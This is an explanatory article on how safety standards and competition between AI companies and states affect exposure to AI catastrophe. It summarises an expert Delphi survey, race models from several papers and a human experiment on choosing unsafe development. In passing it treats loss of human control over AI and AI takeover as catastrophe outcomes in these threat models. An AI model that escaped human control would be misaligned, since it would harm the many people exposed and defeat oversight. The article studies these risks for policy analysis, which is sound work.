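# AI safety standards, competition and exposure to catastrophe

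## What determines exposure to an AI catastrophe

A society's exposure to an AI catastrophe is how likely it is to suffer one and how much harm the catastrophe would cause there. An AI catastrophe is a failure or misuse of AI that causes mass casualties, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. It can happen even when the model works as its developer intended, because an operator can connect the model to equipment it should never control, or a criminal can misuse it.

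Exposure depends heavily on the safety standards that AI developers and operators follow and on the competitive pressure they face. A safety standard is any rule on how people must build, test, release or use AI, whether a company policy, an industry pledge, a technical norm or a law. Competitive pressure is what a company or state expects to lose if it moves more slowly or carefully than its rivals. Someone who looks at only one of these can easily misjudge whether the danger is rising or falling.

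### The four parts of exposure

Exposure to an AI catastrophe depends on four things: how many dangerous systems companies and states build or deploy, how likely each one is to fail or be misused, how far a failure reaches into critical systems, and how well those systems withstand it. Critical systems are services whose failure endangers many people, such as electricity, water, hospitals, payments and communications.

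Most safety standards aim to reduce the chance that a given system fails, but competition also affects how many systems there are. Suppose ten AI systems run in places where a failure could be catastrophic, and each has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. A new rule halves that chance, but competition leads companies to deploy three times as many of these systems. The expected number of failures per year then rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

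| Invented example | Systems | Chance of failure per system, per year | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Rule alone | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Rule and competition | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |

The rule halved each system's chance of failure, but expected failures rose by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, because the number of systems tripled. The total would have fallen only if the number of systems had less than doubled. The rule was still worth having, since thirty systems at the old failure rate would have meant 0.6 expected failures a year.

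Expected losses do not depend on whether failures are independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains, so these totals hold either way. Dependence changes how likely failures are to happen together. If the thirty systems fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 26 percent, against 18 percent for the original ten. If all thirty run on one model with one hidden flaw, the chance of any failure in a year is only 1 percent, but all thirty then fail together. Real deployments partly resemble the second case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, a small number of models already underpin applications in health care, finance and education, and even models developed separately by different companies may share weaknesses.

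A failure can reach critical systems through a shared flaw or through a chain of dependence. Electricity supports communications, communications support logistics and emergency response, and logistics supports hospitals and food supply. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that connections alone do not show that a failure will spread. Alternative suppliers, independent operators and emergency procedures can stop it, provided they still work under the conditions that caused the first failure. A backup that relies on the same network as the main system may fail with it. Failures can also hamper the response to them, because repairs take longer to organise when communications are out, which prolongs the outage.

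*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that resilience of this sort matters most when prevention is difficult. In the invented example, suppose one failure in ten reaches a critical system and backups contain four out of five of those. Serious harm then occurs 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006 times a year. If better backups contained nine out of ten, the figure would fall to 0.003 without any change to the AI models. That is lower than the 0.004 before the rule and the extra deployments.

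Multiplying the four parts shows how they fit together, but it would be a poor forecasting tool because the parts influence one another. For example, a company in a hurry may deploy more systems, test each one less, and connect them to important equipment sooner.

### Kinds of safety standard and who can change them

The easiest standard to change is a company's own policy. Many developers of frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A typical commitment is an if-then rule, such as "if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, then we will tighten security and monitor use". The company writes the framework, judges whether the condition has been met, and can rewrite the text. According to the *International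 AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power, and outside checks on compliance remain limited.

An industry pledge involves more parties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies released their own pledges that December. The signatories can only revise a pledge together, but any one of them can quietly stop keeping it, usually with no consequence beyond embarrassment. A study of earlier voluntary commitments, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

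Standards bodies set technical norms, such as ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A single company cannot rewrite these norms, but it can usually ignore them unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it to comply.

Laws are harder to escape. A law that covers every competitor in a market is a common rule, meaning a limit that binds all of them at once. Legislatures can amend it, and regulators and courts can read it broadly or narrowly. But major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Governments can revoke rules much faster if those rules never passed through a legislature. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of the 2023 US executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with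 the government, which President Trump rescinded after the change of administration.

Some standards fit more than one of these categories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025.

### How competition weakens standards

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then working at OpenAI, set out the basic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The first company with a new kind of system can win customers who later find it costly to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. Safety work takes time and money that the company could have used to release its system sooner.

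If one developer cuts its testing to launch sooner, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut their testing too. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are more dangerous. This process, in which rivals lower their safety standards because each fears losing to the others, is called a race to the bottom. All of them may have preferred that nobody cut testing. Formal race models also show how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on these models.

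The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, watch what customers want, and enter once the regulations are clearer. Some business research suggests that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. To the extent that this is true of AI, developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

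Even a company with no rivals would underinvest in preventing externalities, which are harms that fall on others and that the company therefore does not count in full. A car with faulty brakes endangers its buyer, who might have paid more for better ones, but also pedestrians, who had no say in the sale. Catastrophes are the extreme case because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a firm worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage (invented figures again), at least nine tenths of the loss would fall on other people, however strict the courts were. Competition makes this worse by making it more expensive for a company to take precautions that mostly benefit outsiders.

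Countries face similar pressures. Governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they face a sharper choice between safety and progress when they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. If one country or company slows down or adds safeguards anyway, while its rivals remain free not to, this is called unilateral restraint. Companies may also move to places with looser rules, which limits what one government can do alone.

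### How competition strengthens standards

Drug companies also race to market, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Rivals still compete hard, but they maintain a minimum level of safety. Grey and Segerie wrote in 2025 that AI mostly lacked such a minimum because few applications needed approval before release, liability law was underdeveloped, and customers struggled to judge how safe a product was.

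When customers notice failures, competition can improve safety without a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that reduces such errors lowers its own costs and takes business from the others. Because part of its gain comes at its rivals' expense, it generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The AI provider, however, may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the value that a safer model creates for the agencies.

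That result applies to a narrow range of risks, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic ones and models frequent, low-impact errors that companies can learn from and that more training data can reduce. Customers can compare how often two chatbots give bad advice, but nobody can compare how often they cause a disaster that has not happened yet.

Liability, insurance and reputation give companies broader reasons to be careful, but each has limits. Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, but a court has to establish who caused the harm, and responsibility for an AI system may be spread across a model developer, an application builder, an operator and a user. Insurers can demand precautions in exchange for cover, though some losses would be too large for any insurer to pay. A good reputation is less useful to a company that expects a single breakthrough to put it permanently ahead than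 to one that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

Access to a large regulated market may be the strongest of these incentives. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and maintaining one product that meets them may be cheaper than maintaining two versions. Askell and colleagues cite research showing that competition between regulators can strengthen regulation as well as weaken it.

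Rivals can also agree to cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. Competing aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites this as a parallel for AI companies and governments, which could share incident reports.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify competition as a source of catastrophe. It is a survey that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 (79 percent) completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

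Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. They did this for a business-as-usual future with no additional AI-specific safeguards, and again for a future in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

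"Competitive dynamics" are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. Under business as usual, they scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tying for first place with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 12.0 to 21.6), falling to 7 percent with pragmatic mitigations. The chance fell proportionally less for dangerous capabilities (from 21.5 to 12 percent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (from 21.0 to 12 percent).

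The panel considered racing very dangerous and, on the face of it, fairly responsive to ordinary policy. But Saeri and colleagues warn that they cannot tell whether large drops reflect risks that are easier to reduce or just ones that started high. They also left the mitigations vague on purpose, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. Experts disagreed in their written comments. One saw "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", while another expected companies to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable".

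The percentages deserve caution. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and domain experts often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five when the whole panel picked their three greatest concerns from the full list. The threshold is also fairly low, since $100 billion in losses counts as catastrophic, whereas Grey and Segerie reserve the word for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population. The 16.6 percent also cannot be added to the figures for other risks, because competition causes harm largely through those risks, for instance when a developer rushes out a model that then helps someone carry out a cyberattack.

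The panel's ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible are less sensitive to these problems. For nearly all the risks, it rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable but at most moderately responsible for prevention. It placed the main responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is another instance of the externality problem, because the people with the most control over the danger are mostly different from those it would harm most.

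Unlike a survey, actual cases can show what happens to a particular rule once a particular rival appears. The questions for each case are what the standard required, how competition affected it, and who was exposed as a result.

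## A calculated race between three AI companies

The first case is a calculation from November 2026. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how fast three competing AI companies would develop their models with and without a common safety standard. The standard limits how much of its computing power a company may spend on making its models more capable. The three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* are identical. Each wants to finish first because the winner earns a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out all three.

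### Compute, speed and danger

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which produces stronger models. At full speed, a company puts 45 percent into customers, 5 percent into safety and 50 percent into capability research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

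A company that does less capability research finishes later, but the delay is less than proportional. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish by only about four months, to 22.1 months. This is partly because research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Total compute also doubles every six months whatever the companies decide, so a slower company has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

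A catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The hazard is the rate per month at which one occurs, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

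The hazard arises every month that a powerful model is in use, and again each time a company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both risks but takes time to build. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

A company that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the extra months raise it. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

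### When a company accepts a month of delay

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H. At full speed, V is 0.083. If all three companies took one more month, H would fall from 1.39 to about 1.30 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. V is smaller when the industry is already going slowly, because earlier delay has removed much of the danger. Companies slow down until V has fallen to the amount they lose by taking another month.

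If a common rule delays all three companies by a month, none of them loses ground to a rival. The only cost is that their profits arrive a month later. Gan discounts delayed profits at a rate, r, of 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. Another month of delay is worth it to the industry as long as V ≥ r.

A company that decides alone gains less from waiting. Its research produces only one Nth of the hazard from the industry's N companies, so a month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by V/N. The company still loses r and becomes less likely to win the prize.

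To estimate that last cost, suppose each company's ordinary business is worth 1, whoever wins, and the prize is worth 3. While the three are level, each expects 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. A month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If a company falls one month behind, its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, and it loses roughly 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected value. In general, this loss as a share of expected value is κ(N−1)π/N, where N is the number of companies and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half.

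The company accepts the month only if V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a racing company:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three companies, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, which is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3 percent. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the industry would if it decided jointly. The externality triples the weight of both the discount rate and the prize, because a company that counts only a third of the danger it causes treats every private gain from speed as three times as important.

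### What the race does to the risk

| Who sets the speed | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, unlimited delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

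The companies themselves would be much better off under the common rule. By Gan's payoff formula, each is worth more than three times as much at the slow pace as in the race, because it is much more likely to survive to collect the payoff. But the companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to go at that pace. Once everyone is going slowly, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent needed to stop a company from speeding up.

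Compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end a research share of 0.06 percent is more than all the compute the company had at the start. Somebody would have to pay for that growth for almost six years while the AI models improved very slowly, and Gan acknowledges that the model takes the growth of compute as given. The version with at most 12 months of delay requires much less, but it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

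The common rule maximises the companies' joint value, but it does not set the best pace for society. The calculation leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which would favour going faster, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favour going even slower.

### One company slows down alone

Gan finds that if one company adopts the pace of the common rule, 0.06 percent, while its two rivals remain unrestricted, the rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A company that adopts a milder limit, cutting its research to 10 percent, achieves a similar share: 30 percent of the reduction from a common rule at 10 percent.

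The careful company removes nearly all of its own third of the hazard, but either of the other two can still cause the catastrophe. If those two had not slowed at all, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61 percent, so their slowing accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. The 27 percent also looks low partly because the probability changes little with the hazard when the danger is very high. Measured by cumulative hazard, the careful company alone achieves about 40 percent of the common rule's reduction.

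The company that shows restraint finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to roughly 1 percent. A company that cared only about its own value would not do this, because even allowing for better odds of survival, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles.

The rivals might not slow down either. If one of three companies shows a little restraint, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a company's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

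### More safety research, and open publication

Governments could instead require more safety work without regulating speed. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk from racing falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1 percent.

The companies undo part of the improvement by racing faster. With more safety knowledge, a month of delay removes less danger, so V drops below 8.3 percent and the companies raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. In a second calculation, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. The risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent, and about a quarter of the gain is lost. Most of the remaining risk arises because a race leaves little time for safety knowledge to build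 up.

The size of this rebound is doubtful. A company that uses 25 percent of its compute for safety and 75 percent for capability research has none left to serve customers. This does not lower its payoff in the model, which leaves out revenue from customers, but a real company could not do it for long. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Gan applies the result to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed, and concludes that the accord could lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

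If every company instead publishes its capability findings in full as soon as it has them, they all work from one shared frontier, and extra research by one company brings the finish forward for everybody. No company can get ahead, so there is no race. Each company's research also changes the shared hazard and the shared finish date in the same proportion, so the company weighs the whole danger against the whole gain. The condition for accepting a month of delay becomes V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule, even though no authority has set a limit.

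Publishing research removes the reward for speed only if publication is complete and immediate. A delayed release gives the publisher a head start, and research kept private brings the reward back. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out. Perhaps more importantly, the calculation ignores any help that published findings would give attackers, because the catastrophe in the model comes from AI that its developers cannot control, not from people who misuse it.

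### How much depends on the inputs

Gan assumes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking it, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing companies would put 50 percent of their compute into research, then works backwards to the value of κ that would make them do so, 0.075, without using data on real AI markets. The model calculates how much slower and safer development would be under a common rule if these assumptions were right, and how strong the contest for the prize must be to explain such a fast race.

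How much of the extra risk is due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize for speed is removed first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company is first made to count all the danger it causes, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

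Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for an AI takeover by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, and a racing company demands about 7 times as much safety from a month of delay as the industry would, rather than 33 times. The contest's average share of the blame falls to 44 percent, so a policy aimed only at the prize would not address the larger cause, the externality.

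The explanation fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because companies that count only a third of the danger would then choose more than 50 percent research even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those figures are not directly comparable because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

When a takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent research a stable choice. Published forecasts of the takeoff's length have medians between 9 and 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, companies in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put all the compute they can into research. The common rule still lowers the risk to 10 percent or less in those cases, so its advantage over racing is much less sensitive to these changes than any particular percentage is.

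### Cutting corners, and the number of companies

The idea of calculating an AI race goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, but not its speed. Each team's capability is a random value between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

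Each team also has a level of enmity, e, which measures how much it minds a rival's success. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero where that expression is negative. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces the two-team figure to zero.

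The older model differs from Gan's mainly in what a company gives up to get ahead. In the older model, only the winner's safety matters, and a team can be perfectly safe if it accepts a lower chance of winning. Gan holds safety effort constant and makes speed the source of danger, so every company's research adds to the hazard, even if the company loses.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model speed and safety as competing for the same resources. Their companies race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When a fixed pool of industry resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. They also find a critical number of companies above which the expected payoff of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the companies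 still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a company that stays out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

In Gan's model, each new company brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. The safety gain a company requires to accept a month of delay still rises, from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. But this assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, individual companies may slow down as more join, though the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five. In all the models, a race with more companies is more dangerous, but the models differ on whether each company becomes more reckless.

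Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also disagree with Gan about resources and restraint. They find that more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but raise or lower catastrophic risk depending on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. With only a few companies, extra resources can increase safety as well as speed, so a limit on compute could make catastrophe more likely. They are also more hopeful about unilateral restraint. If one company can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too and all of them may benefit, whereas in Gan's race the response depends on the size of the prize. Such a commitment is hard to make credible when a company can quietly rewrite its own policy.

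### Waiting for a rival's mistake

Companies may also delay a release so that a competitor makes the first mistake. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can release a product now or test it first and release it later. Early release gives a lasting advantage in market share. It also reveals whether the product is safe, and because the two companies use similar technology, the rival learns something about the safety of its own product.

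Suppose each product has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5 in liability, so releasing a product untested loses 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5). Waiting one period allows a perfect test. If the risks are moderately correlated, there is a 72 percent chance that both products are safe, in which case a company that released first keeps 70 percent of the later market instead of half. That advantage is worth 0.144 on average (0.2 × 0.72), more than the 0.1 loss, so both companies release their products untested.

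If the first mover kept only 60 percent, the advantage would be worth 0.072. Each company would then release early only if it expected the other to, since two companies that enter together share the initial loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the first mover kept only 55 percent, both companies would wait.

When tests are poor and the two technologies are very similar, the opposite problem can arise, with too little early release for the companies' joint profits. A rival's release is then the best test available, so each company would like the other to go first. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the outcome shifts from a race to the bottom, to too little early release, and then to no early release, whether the companies compete or cooperate. When the harm to society is large, however, Choi and colleagues find that the public is generally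 better off if nobody releases early.

All of this depends on the first failure being survivable and the company being able to withdraw the product. In Gan's race, the first catastrophe ends the game for everyone, so nobody can learn from it. The waiting model suits failures such as a faulty medical or financial system that harms many people before its maker takes it offline, but it is of little use for studying a permanent loss of control.

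### When high risk stops the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below the companies' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only when the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

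They summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), permanent restraint cannot last. This is the extra profit growth both companies would get by racing together, and the danger is too small to outweigh it.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and restraint can both last. Each company holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race.
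- Above (1−g)α, a race at full speed regardless of the danger cannot last. Even against a rival that never slows down, a company in the lead gains by pausing for a while.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both companies would prefer joint restraint. But a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival races ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. A common rule could help even if it didn't change anyone's profits, because it would give each company a reason to expect the other to show restraint.

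Gan's companies race despite a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. This apparent contradiction arises largely because Gan fits κ to make the companies race at high risk. If every hazard in the model doubled while κ stayed the same, V would double too and the companies would slow down. The remaining difference is that Gan's companies pick one research share for the whole takeoff period and cannot reward a rival for slowing down.

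The two models also differ on the effect of better safety research. It makes companies race faster in Gan's model, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint. In their model, companies face no risk if they advance at exactly the speed of safety, so they give up less by keeping to that speed when safety progresses faster. In Gan's model, every pace carries some risk. High risk does not always stop companies from racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model either. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

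Knowing what a rival can do has opposite effects in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues find that it increases the danger. In their example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when everyone's capabilities are public, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder at intermediate levels of risk, because a company can secretly build a large lead before its rival reacts. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make a single choice and cannot respond to each other. AI companies release systems repeatedly over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation on this point.

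### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

The bleakest result comes from Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. Two players, companies or countries, decide whether to deploy an AGI worth V (here the value of the AI, not of a month). The player that deploys first invests I. With probability p the system is safe, and the first mover gets all of V while the other gets nothing. With probability 1 − p there is a disaster and each loses D. The leader therefore expects pV − (1−p)D − I, and the follower expects −(1−p)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and a player prefers to lead whenever V > I/p.

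However, a player expects to profit from deploying only if V is greater than (I + (1−p)D)/p. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If p is 0.6, I is 1 and D is 10, the region runs from about 1.7 to 8.3. Doubling D, the size of the disaster, to 20 raises the upper end to 15 but leaves the lower end unchanged, so players are just as likely to deploy even though deploying has a worse expected result.

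A player is even more willing to deploy if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. If D is 10, going first seems to prevent 0.1 × 10 = 1 of expected harm. That covers the entire investment, so the player would deploy an AGI of any value. The size of the disaster matters again in this version, but a larger disaster gives the player more reason to move sooner.

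The result depends on what happens if a player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster, so holding back does not reduce the danger. In Gan's race, a company that delays removes its own third of the hazard, so the size of the hazard affects its decision. Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race between two well-matched players better than the years before, when each can still slow down without the other finishing immediately.

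*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how much countries' incentives change when restraint does reduce the risk of catastrophe. Two countries choose between a moratorium and a race. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, while a country that kept to the moratorium wins safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If two equally capable countries have a joint moratorium, a country that breaks it is more likely to win but takes on the 15 percent risk if it does. When W is 0.3 or less, breaking the moratorium is never worthwhile, however much speed the country gains, so self-interest is enough to sustain it.

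The value the loser keeps is therefore critical in both models, and Tan proposes changing it directly through agreements to share the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 10, the loser would need about 44 percent of the value for players to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Tan also considers requiring the first mover to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentive would require a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster. No company or state could afford that for a global disaster, but smaller deposits would still raise the threshold for deployment.

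Gan's figures also suggest that a smaller prize would help. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and κ stayed the same, racing companies would cut their research share from 50 to about 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. That is a slightly larger reduction than Gan gets from increasing every company's safety research fivefold.

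## An experiment on choosing speed over safety

Models of AI races assume that companies work out the most profitable speed and choose it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what real people choose in a simple race. No safety standard applied, and the only deterrent to cutting corners was the chance that a player would lose their own winnings.

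### The game

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each player acted as a company racing one competitor for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, in experimental currency units (ECUs) worth 2 pence each. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 ECU, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

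The game lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ended with probability 0.2, which makes nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 ECUs, or the two split it if they tied. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

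Here is an invented pair playing with the 60 percent cap:

| Round | Player A | Player B | Pay (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 2.5, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

If the game ends here, A wins by half a step and has 108.4 ECUs, including the prize. A chose Unsafe in three rounds out of five, so the chance of a setback is 36 percent and A expects to keep about 69 ECUs. B keeps 6.6 ECUs, or 13 pence. If A had chosen Safe in the last round, the two would have tied, and A would have expected to keep only about 43 ECUs. With a 90 percent cap, A would still have done better by choosing Unsafe in the last round, expecting about 50 ECUs instead of 36.

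Over a whole game, the cap matters much more. These are a player's expected earnings, in ECUs, if neither player ever changes their choice:

| Player's choice, rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

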